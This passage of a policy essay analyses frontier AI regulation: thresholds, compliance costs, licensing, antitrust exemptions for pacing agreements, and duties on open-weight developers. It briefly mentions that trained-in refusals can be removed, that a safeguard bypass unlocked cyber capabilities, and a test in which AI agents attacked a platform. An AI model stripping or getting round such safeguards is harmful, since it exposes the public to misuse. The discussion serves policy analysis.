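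Inference, the computation a model uses when it answers, does not count towards any of these thresholds. A model can do better by reasoning for longer or producing many answers and choosing among them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that uses inference heavily. Companies are increasingly able to do this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first screen, but not rely on them alone.

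Moving the threshold cannot fix both problems. Raising it would exempt the companies that are well behind the frontier, but also more small models with dangerous abilities. Lowering it would cover more of those models, but also more companies well behind the frontier.

### Other ways to draw the line

California's governor asked for an expert report on frontier AI policy after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as imperfect proxies, because they divide a continuous range of risk in two and must use something measurable even when the danger is not. It recommends choosing a measure that fits the purpose of the rule, and using training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter. The main practical advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it before training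 begins, so they know early which duties to expect.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to weigh similar points when it recommends new definitions, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. The statute also says the heavier duties should fall on "well-resourced" developers. The legislature therefore chose the group, but the department still has to judge what counts as well-resourced.

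A threshold in dollars of training cost spares anyone who can train cheaply. The final version of SB 1047 covered only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute, so that models would drop out of the law as computation got cheaper. That would have helped companies that repeat the leaders' work a few years later. Michigan's pending bill instead covers cheap models from companies with expensive research programmes. It applies to a developer that has spent over $100 million on models in the past 12 months and spends more than $5 million on compute for a single model. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that regulators can compare costs fairly across developers, and a company that owns its chips could presumably report a lower figure than one that rents them.

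Capability tests are much better suited to preventing misuse. They would exempt large models that turn out to be harmless and cover small ones that can, say, find software vulnerabilities. They favour developers of big general-purpose products over small specialists in risky fields such as biology. But test results come only after training, too late for duties that apply during it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. A statute could reduce that problem by having outsiders run the tests, but somebody would still have to decide which models to test, and a compute threshold is one obvious way to do that.

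Thresholds based on user numbers put the burden on popular products. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users, and the AI Act lets the Commission consider how many business users a model has. This approach benefits new entrants, which start with few customers, and laboratories that keep a powerful model for their own staff. It is a poor test for catastrophic risk because it can miss those internal models, and one malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. It suits harms that grow with use, such as large-scale manipulation.

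Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. In their sample text, the law covers a developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American firms were at the frontier in 2025. Start-ups would be exempt. A covered company would be responsible for all its frontier work, including small models that a compute threshold would miss.

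Supporters of regulating companies rather than individual models argue mainly that much of the danger does not come from any single model. A company may guard an algorithmic secret badly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or combine two models that are safe apart and dangerous together. Regulating the company also avoids disputes about when an altered model becomes a new one. The law could require the company to report regularly on any major new abilities it has found, whatever it calls the models that have them.

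One objection to a spending threshold is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already deal with this trick, and that it would be obvious in such a small industry. They admit that they have no very good answer to cheap but dangerous models from companies far below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of general measures of company size because some leading AI developers have few employees, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. A test based on AI spending largely avoids covering such huge firms, but it could still miss small developers, which may also spend little.

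A spending threshold also becomes outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the firms at the frontier, and what they spend, to change far more slowly than the models do. They may be right about the firms, but spending has grown very fast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate research spending. A threshold of $1 billion a year applied to these figures would have missed Anthropic in 2023, and by late 2026 would have covered companies spending a fortieth of Anthropic's annual rate.

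## Licences and compliance costs: established developers and new entrants

Once a developer meets the threshold for a rule, its market position depends on what the rule costs both it and its rivals. Identical duties can favour companies that already sell models, because they have more revenue to cover the costs and a record that customers know. A licence requirement can raise costs and also keep out of the market any company that fails to get a licence.

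### Fixed costs and company size

Suppose again that compliance costs a developer $5 million a year. Much of this cost is fixed, meaning it stays about the same however much the company sells. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon takes the same work whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. In the table, each company is assumed to keep 20 cents of profit from each dollar of revenue.

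| Yearly revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue | $5 million as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| $500 million | 1% | 5% |
| $50 million | 10% | 50% |

The $5 million compliance bill takes half of the smallest company's profit but is negligible for the largest. Many entrants have no profit and pay from their investors' money, so the bill leaves them fewer months before they must raise more. The table slightly overstates the difference, because a company that releases ten models a year has more to test than a company with one.

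### Delay, legal doubt and reputation

A six-month wait for approval also costs an entrant more than an established developer, which can keep selling its previous model. An entrant with $120 million in the bank and costs of $10 million a month would spend half its money before its first sale. Its model would also become dated during the wait. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in mid-2026, a gap about as long as the wait.

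Unclear rules have a similar effect, because a legal question costs a small company as much to answer as a large one. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, already causes this problem. When a researcher finds a security flaw that also affects a competitor's model, company lawyers often can't say quickly whether the two companies may discuss it. Just Security points out that start-ups have the fewest resources for such reviews. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with no start-up members.

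Customers may add to established developers' advantage. A bank that cannot judge a model's safety itself will probably feel safer buying from a well-known supplier with extensive compliance records.

Regulators often base standards on what the leading companies already do. If a standard requires developers to monitor how people use a model, a company that runs the model on its own servers would find it easier to comply than Cohere, a Canadian developer that also installs models on its customers' premises.

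Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, cites credit rating agencies as a precedent in his September 2026 essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. In 1975 the American securities regulator designated three agencies whose ratings counted under its capital rules, but it published no criteria for others to qualify. Gomez notes that there were only three twenty-five years later, but leaves out that the regulator had admitted four more and that mergers brought the number back down. Still, new applicants had no published criteria to meet until Congress changed the system in 2006.

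### Raising rivals' costs

A company may support a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs", a name Steven Salop and David Scheffman gave it in 1983.

A fixed compliance cost helps an established company only if it causes a rival to close, stay out of the market, or spend less on improving its product. The cost doesn't force the rival to charge more for its next sale, because an auditor's bill of $5 million a year is the same whether or not the rival makes that sale.

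Suppose a rival has $50 million in revenue and $4 million in profit. The rule turns that profit into a loss of $1 million, and the rival closes. If the established company wins a fifth of the rival's sales and keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar, it gains

$50 million × 0.2 × 0.6 = $6 million a year.

Its own compliance costs $5 million, so it comes out $1 million ahead, and further ahead if the rule closes several such rivals.

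An exemption for small companies defeats this version of the strategy. Under SB 53 the rival would not carry the heavier duties, so the established company would pay its $5 million and gain nothing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in an August 2026 reply to the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that SB 53 completely exempts companies below its revenue threshold. The second claim is slightly overstated, because companies below that threshold still have the lighter duties if they train models above the compute threshold.

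The exemption also protects only small rivals. A market leader may worry most about a fast-growing company with $600 million in revenue, and SB 53 covers that company if it trains a large enough model. But a company's motive for supporting a rule doesn't show whether the rule is good, since a testing requirement could put a rival out of business and also prevent a disaster.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

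The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides some evidence on how customers respond when a new law makes them nervous about their suppliers. The regulation, which governs the use of personal data, took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the technology vendors that more than 27,000 top websites around the world used before and after that date for services such as advertising and visitor statistics.

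In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites cut their use of vendors by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data and from growth in the relative shares of vendors owned by Facebook and Google. Websites' consent requests did not explain the increase.

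By the end of 2018 both overall changes had disappeared. Perhaps websites dropped vendors out of caution and took them back when the first months passed without incident. But the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators scrutinised most. This lasting effect may be the better guide to frontier AI, where officials would closely watch a handful of companies.

In other ways the GDPR is a poor comparison for frontier AI rules. It applies to small companies as well as large ones, and a website could be held responsible for what its vendors did with visitors' data. SB 53 puts its duties on developers and exempts the smaller ones from most of them. A bank that buys from an exempt start-up breaks no rule, so it has less reason to drop the start-up than a website had to drop a small vendor. The bank would have more reason to do so if legislators made businesses responsible for the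 models they buy.

### How heavy the burden is

In 2023 The Future Society, an advocacy body, put the cost of compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in each model. For a model that cost $100 million, this is between $70,000 and $1.34 million. The estimate predates all four frontier AI laws, so it does not include requirements such as the Illinois audit. Its percentages also can't be applied to cheap models. If compliance costs a fixed $1.34 million, it adds 27% to the budget of a $5 million model.

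Even a compliance cost much higher than the illustrative $5 million a year would be tiny for the leading companies. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 works out at about $4.5 million an hour, so $5 million would pay for little more than an hour of it. The usual reply to the worry about compliance costs is therefore Belfield's argument that a company that can pay for the training run can also pay for the scrutiny.

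Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give a reason to doubt that reply. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two companies would split that quantity into Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Frontier AI seems to have features of a natural monopoly because training a model is very expensive and answering one more question costs very little, as the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued. Goldstein and Salib answer that only the best model in the world is that expensive to train. Each further improvement takes a multiple of the previous amount of compute, so a company that accepts a slightly weaker model saves most of the money. Training methods also keep getting more efficient. Developers such as Meta and DeepSeek therefore release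 models that would have been among the best six months earlier, at a fraction of the leaders' cost.

Narechania and Sitaraman also expect a leader to pull further ahead as its users supply it with training data. Goldstein and Salib think this matters less now that developers have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Engineers can build those problems without having any users.

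If Goldstein and Salib are right, the training run is not much of a barrier to a company that follows close behind, and compliance costs could matter more to it than the usual reply suggests. A badly designed rule could also destroy more competition. If AI is instead a natural monopoly, a few companies will dominate it with or without the rules, and exempting start-ups will not change much.

Compliance may also get cheaper. The Institute for Law & AI suggested in 2026 that AI systems could automate much of the work. For example, a start-up could rent a leading model to draft its transparency report. Automation would help less with audits that must by law be independent, and it would not shorten the wait for an official's decision.

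Some supporters of regulation add that clear rules help entrants, because a certificate can stand in for a reputation. A hospital that has never heard of a company might buy from it if an official body had tested its model. The idea makes sense, but in the first months of the GDPR, website operators kept the vendors they knew. Exempting entrants would also leave them without a certificate unless the law let them volunteer for the tests.

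### Licences and approval before release

A company can borrow money to pay an auditor, but it can't buy its way past a refused licence. Even an agency that has never refused anyone can keep companies out, because developers spend most of the money before they learn the decision. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and will earn $1.3 billion if officials approve it. Investors give an established developer a 95% chance of approval and an entrant, which the officials don't know, a 75% chance. The expected earnings are

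- established developer: 0.95 × $1.3 billion = $1.235 billion;
- entrant: 0.75 × $1.3 billion = $0.975 billion.

The investors fund the first and not the second, so the entrant never applies and the agency's record shows no refusals.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. Critics replied that the companies that already had such models would get licences most easily. Congress adopted neither proposal.

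A similar proposal followed in June 2026, when Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for rules modelled on aircraft certification. An approved third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

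The Commerce Department imposed something close to a licence requirement on Anthropic. It told the company to get approval before giving any foreign user access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, because officials believed that a way around the safeguards unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic replied that other available models could easily do the same, according to Fortune (2026), but took both models offline that evening. The controls lasted 18 days. A power to block releases can therefore badly hurt an established company, but a start-up whose only product was one of those models would have had nothing left to sell.

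How much an approval system favours established companies depends a good deal on its details. One proposed American framework would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the evaluation deadline. A deadline protects entrants from an endless wait, but it also weakens the safeguard, because an understaffed agency will let models through unexamined.

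Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, would move the main check away from the release date. She told Axios for *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that companies have such strong reasons to launch quickly that anything required beforehand could be rushed. She prefers regular assessments, perhaps every quarter, of the most capable models inside each company. This would probably suit entrants too, since they could start selling without waiting for an assessment. It would do less to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model the week after an assessment.

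### Slowing the frontier

In September 2026 the argument moved from who may release a model to how fast anyone should improve one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development faster than safety work could keep up. He also pointed to a test that summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. More than 1,100 people, including senior scientists at OpenAI and Meta, signed a related statement. According to The AI Daily Brief, the statement asked only that the American government support international work on the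 tools that pacing would need.

By November, Amodei wanted much of this in legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines measures including audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Without a statute, companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever the companies' reasons. A joint pause looks very much like such an agreement. Even if a court did consider the reasons, safety might not be a successful defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' association, which said it had banned competitive bidding to protect public safety.

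A company that pauses alone runs little legal risk because it has agreed to nothing, but it also achieves little. An effective joint pause needs firm commitments, checks on each member and penalties for leaving, and these features would prove an unlawful agreement. Felstead adds that a statutory duty to stop would remove most of the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July. Schiff's office presented it mainly as a defence against foreign companies that distil American models (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The bill would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about certain security risks. It would also exempt agreements to delay or limit the training, development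 or release of AI if their only purpose is to reduce those risks. A House amendment from Representative Bob Latta, the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, has narrower wording on delay. It covers the exchange of information or assistance to coordinate a delay, whereas the Senate bill covers the agreement itself. Senators had also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

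The Senate bill has real safeguards. A company that relies on the exemption must prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action served any purpose other than the permitted one. Companies must notify the Justice Department before starting a joint delay. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase the risks overall.

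But the companies do not need the department's approval, and the department must keep their notice secret from the public. The text rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts in the clause on sharing information, but has no matching sentence for agreements to delay. An agreement whose real aim was to raise prices would still fail the purpose test, though a challenger harmed by it might struggle to learn what the companies had told the government.

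People who gave the sponsors' offices input on the bill argue for it in Just Security. In their example, several companies want to let the government examine new models for longer than the 30 days in the current voluntary scheme. Each may fear losing customers if it waits alone, and an agreement to wait together could be illegal. They also stress that the exemption would cover start-ups that are not members of the Frontier Model Forum.

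Opponents think such exemptions would help the leading developers protect their lead. Gomez, who runs a competitor, Cohere, calls the companies asking for them a cartel, though he agrees that AI needs guardrails. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing the race. In his essay, Amodei promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is unlikely to reassure companies that lack that advantage.

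Whether pacing would lock in the current ranking of developers depends on whom it slows. Suppose a challenger is six months behind the leader. If only the leader stops for three months, the gap shrinks to three. If everyone must work at half speed, the challenger needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level. If all companies agree to stop at a set capability level, the challenger can catch up but not overtake, while the leader saves the cost of its next training run and keeps its existing customers.

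Amodei says that he wants to slow only the very best models and leave those catching up alone, which would hurt Anthropic's own business. That answers the objection to his preferred version, but the bill does not require that version. Felstead describes one scheme that is closer to a common ceiling, in which other developers also pause work on similar models when one company's model fails a safety test. Under the bill the companies would choose between these designs, so Congress would be leaving the decision to businesses that stand to gain or lose from it.

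In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that officials could correct outdated guidance more easily than Congress could correct a statute. However, Just Security points out that guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so a company that followed it could still face a lawsuit.

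Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate in September for binding standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. If legislators wrote them badly, such standards could also keep established developers ahead. But a new entrant could at least read the draft and object publicly before it took effect, which it could not do with a secret notice to the Justice Department.

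## Safety duties and developers who release their model weights

A model's weights are its trained parameters. A closed developer keeps them on its own servers, and customers use the model through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. An open-weight developer publishes them, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model. Many safety duties depend on the developer still having control of its model after release. An open-weight developer no longer has that control, and although it can pay for an audit, it can't pay to get control back.

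### What a developer can still do after release

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's servers, where staff or software can look for signs of an attack. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer sends the developer nothing, so the developer can monitor only the copies it hosts. Other companies that host the model can monitor their own customers. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often the ones that can stop misuse most cheaply. A legislature could therefore require hosts to monitor their customers, which would cover much business use but not criminals who run private copies.

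Blocking a user is just as hard for open-weight developers, who can't cancel an account as closed developers do. They can forbid certain uses in their licences, or check who customers are before sending them the weights. But Glenn points out in *Build an American Third-Path for AI* that a contract can't stop a determined recipient from copying the files.

Safeguards are hard to keep in place once a developer releases a model's weights. Users can leave out any filter that runs alongside the model. Refusals trained into the model last a little longer, but users can train them away, sometimes "with trivial ease", according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. Developers have to add more durable protection before release, for example by keeping dangerous material out of the training text. If someone finds a flaw later, the developer can publish a corrected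 version but can't make anyone install it.

An open-weight developer also cannot withdraw a model. Anthropic could take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline when the Commerce Department restricted them. An open-weight developer under the same order could delete the files from its website, but every existing copy would keep working. The European Commission's power to order a recall has the same limit.

An open-weight developer can meet other duties in full before release, such as writing a safety framework, hiring an auditor, guarding the weights until publication and testing for dangerous abilities. The testing has to be more thorough, because testers must consider what the model could do after someone modifies it. Tests after release are less useful. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes a Massachusetts bill, which Anthropic endorsed, that required independent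 tests for catastrophic risks every six months. If such a test found a new danger a year after release, a closed developer could fix it, but an open-weight developer could do little more than warn people.

Incident reporting may be less of a burden for open-weight developers because they can report only the incidents they hear about, and they hear about fewer. This means the public also learns about fewer incidents.

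### Open models in the existing laws

The EU AI Act partly exempts open models. Under Article 53, a provider that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, with information on its architecture and use, does not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

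The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold, so publishing its weights would not excuse Meta from testing, mitigating risks or reporting incidents. Openness complicates mitigation most, since the developer can't rely on monitoring or on limiting access. The Code of Practice makes this a little easier by treating such measures as examples of what a provider might do, and by ending the duty to secure a model's weights once the provider has published them.

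Below the systemic-risk threshold, who gets the exemption depends on what "open source" means. The Act excludes models that developers monetise, as Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. Developers use the term more loosely, for models such as Llama whose licences restrict some commercial uses. An official who interprets the definition can therefore give one company an advantage over another.

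California's SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, but very little in it requires developers to control a model after release. It defines deployment to include making a model available for copying and modification, so the duty to publish a transparency report applies to open releases. A large developer's framework must cover the security of "unreleased" weights, which leaves the developer free to release them. Because developers write their own frameworks, an open-weight developer can also avoid promising anything it couldn't do. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, required developers to be able to shut their models down, though its final version limited this to copies under their control.

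New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law and also has no exemption for open-weight developers. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been harder on open-weight developers, who would have had to rule out harm from modified versions as well. The 2026 amendments dropped the ban. The two state laws now burden open and closed developers about equally.

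### An economic model of openness rules

Qiu and colleagues study exemptions like the EU's as a game between two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it to a particular field. A regulator has already announced how open a model must be to avoid some compliance costs.

The companies first bargain over how to split the revenue. The generalist then chooses an openness level ω, from almost 0 for a closed model to 1 for a model with everything public and no restrictions on use. Finally the specialist pays to improve the model's performance from α₀ to α₁, and the revenue they share equals α₁. Their profits are

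- generalist: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p;
- specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω.

Here δ is the generalist's negotiated share, ε is the value of a reputation for openness, and c is the cost of running the model. The generalist pays the compliance cost p only if ω is below the regulator's threshold, θ. Openness makes the model cheaper for the specialist to improve, but the generalist gives up income from selling access.

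The table shows the results of these formulas for round numbers, with ε = 0.1, c = 0.01 and one unit of revenue worth $1 billion. The revenue shares are assumptions.

| Model | Rule | Generalist's share (δ) | Generalist's choice | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (α₀ = 0.1) | None | 50% | Closed | $49 million | $50 million |
| Weak | θ = 0.3, p = $10 million | 70% | Opens to 0.3 | $60 million | $70 million |
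| Strong (α₀ = 1) | None | 50% | Closed | $490 million | $500 million |
| Strong | θ = 0.2, p = $300 million | 50% | Opens to 0.2 | $237 million | $616 million |
| Strong | θ = 0.2, p = $100 million | 50% | Closed | $390 million | $500 million |

With the weak model, the rule is a Pareto improvement for the two companies. They can't reach that result alone because the specialist doesn't trust the generalist to open the model. Without the rule, if the specialist agreed to give the generalist a 70% share, the generalist would keep the model closed and earn $69 million, leaving the specialist $30 million. The compliance cost reduces the generalist's profit from staying closed to $59 million, slightly less than it earns by opening, so the specialist can safely accept the smaller share of a larger total.

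With the strong model, the generalist already earns a lot from selling access. A compliance cost of $300 million leads it to open the model. This transfers profit to the specialist, but in this example the generalist loses more than the specialist gains. At $100 million, the generalist prefers to pay and keep the model closed, so the rule costs it money without making the model more open. Qiu and colleagues find that if both the threshold and the cost are too high, the generalist withdraws from the market.

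Qiu and colleagues conclude that as models improve, openness rules become less able to help both sides and can at most move profit between them. Frontier models are strong by definition, so a regulator setting an openness threshold for them would probably be choosing who profits, unless the legislature had already set the threshold. But the paper's economic model doesn't include rival developers or, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, safety risks, so it can't show whether a frontier model should be open at all.

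### The dispute of 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and planned to publish the model's weights on July 27. Kimi K3 beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), though Glenn reports that it trailed them in broader independent tests.

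The next day Dean Ball, who had co-written the proposal to regulate companies by their AI spending and had just joined OpenAI, posted a long comment on X. Ball argued that open-weight models discourage investment in better ones. He also guessed that the Trump administration would come to see creating "regulatory risk" as its best strategy against Chinese models. Agencies would issue warnings, which needn't be well justified, until banks and other regulated businesses stopped using the models, so no ban would be necessary.

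David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and now co-chair of his council of science advisers, replied that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Dellinger (2026), who quotes both men in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, adds that Sacks reportedly holds nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI and has long opposed regulating it. In another post, listed by The AI Daily Brief, Ball pointed out that American agencies were already blocking Chinese AI. That supports his prediction but doesn't answer the charge about motives. Ball had said in his original comment, though, that he might be fine with open models as risky as Kimi K3.

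Officials discussed sanctions. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts the claim because Fable 5 had been available for only a short time.

An industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. Masnick credits Nvidia with organising it, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They conceded that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in open models.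 They also defended distillation as a normal technique, while accepting targeted legal action against unlawful copying.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the letter's original signatories. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By August 3, the list on Microsoft's copy of the letter had grown to more than 270 names, including Amazon, SpaceX and Cohere but not Anthropic.

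On July 27, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would protect American AI companies without stopping attackers. He asked instead for tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Masnick responded with a headline saying that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". This criticism is unfair to the testing proposal, which would apply to Anthropic too, but fairer to the other two measures, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors whatever Amodei's reasons for wanting them.

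In October the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a condition on the antitrust exemption that leading developers wanted. Under the plan in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, any developer using the exemption would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Competition among companies hosting the models would then push prices down towards the cost of computing. A developer that preferred to keep all its models closed could choose not to claim the exemption. The proposal would also give somebody the power to decide which models are capable enough to count and safe enough to release.

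### Who gains under each option

The table shows the likely commercial effects of these proposals and of a stricter duty to monitor and withdraw models. It leaves out effects on safety.

| Option | US closed labs | US open developers | Chinese open developers | Chip sellers | Firms and researchers using free models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new restrictions | Lose some pricing power | Stay free to publish, with strong Chinese rivals | Gain | Gain | Gain |
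| Restrictions on Chinese models in the US | Gain | Gain, unless they build on Chinese models | Lose American customers | Probably lose a little | Lose |
| A duty on every developer to monitor users and withdraw models | Gain | Lose heavily | Lose American customers | Probably lose | Lose |
| The same pre-release tests for all capable models | Pay for tests; gain if open rivals fail | Depends on the results | Depends on whether the rule reaches them | Little change | Wait longer |
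| Chip controls and action against distillation | Gain | Gain from weaker rivals | Lose | Lose Chinese sales | Get weaker Chinese models |
| The Manhattan Institute's trade | Gain legal protection; lose some sales | Face new free competitors | Lose users | Gain | Gain |

Chip sellers benefit from almost anything that increases the number of models in use, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to back the letter, and another to dislike Amodei's alternative, which would restrict its sales to China. American developers of open models have more mixed interests. The Manhattan Institute's proposed trade would promote open models, but a small company that specialises in them might struggle if OpenAI gave away comparable ones every year.

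Restrictions on Chinese models would probably hurt law-abiding users most. Stout notes that placing a company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, restricts exports to that company but doesn't stop an American from downloading its published model. The listing would still deter a bank from using the model, but not a criminal. Researchers would also lose out because they can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

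If Ball's argument about investment were right, it would change the table's last column, because users of free models also depend on someone paying to develop better ones. Stout replies that free substitutes are little threat if customers still want to pay for the best model, and that if customers switch, the best model wasn't worth its price. This reply overlooks the time a company needs to recover its costs. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $150 million a month until a free equivalent appears. If that takes twelve months, the company earns $1.8 billion. If it takes five, the company earns only $750 million and should not have trained the model, even though customers were willing to pay for it. So far, however, free models have not discouraged the leading companies from investing. Anthropic's spending on computing rose enormously between 2023 and 2026, while open models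 were catching up.

### Whether irreversible risk justifies a heavier burden

Supporters of stricter duties reply that open-weight developers should carry a heavier burden if their releases are more dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. Tech Policy Press argues that publishing weights is a business decision and shouldn't excuse a company from reducing foreseeable risks.

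An invented example shows how much irreversibility can matter. Suppose testers have a 2% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and misuse of that ability would cause $50 million of damage a month. A closed developer notices and stops the misuse after one month. An open-weight model stays in use for 24 months. The expected damage is

- closed: 0.02 × $50 million × 1 = $1 million;
- open: 0.02 × $50 million × 24 = $24 million.

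To make the open release as safe as the closed one, testers would have to reduce their chance of missing the ability to about 0.08%. A rule that held both developers to the same expected damage would therefore require much better testing from the open developer, and this would not be favouritism towards the closed one.

But these figures assume that attackers have no alternative. If another free model with the same ability would appear in five months anyway, the release adds only five months of damage, or $5 million. The danger a model adds to what people can already get is called its marginal risk. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, considered marginal risk in 2024 and, as Glenn recounts, found too little evidence to justify general restrictions on the open models of the time. This approach is weak when several companies release similar models together, because each can say that the others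 make its own release harmless.

The example also overstates closed developers' control. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese labs had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a developer can miss misuse on that scale, it may need much longer than a month to stop an attacker.

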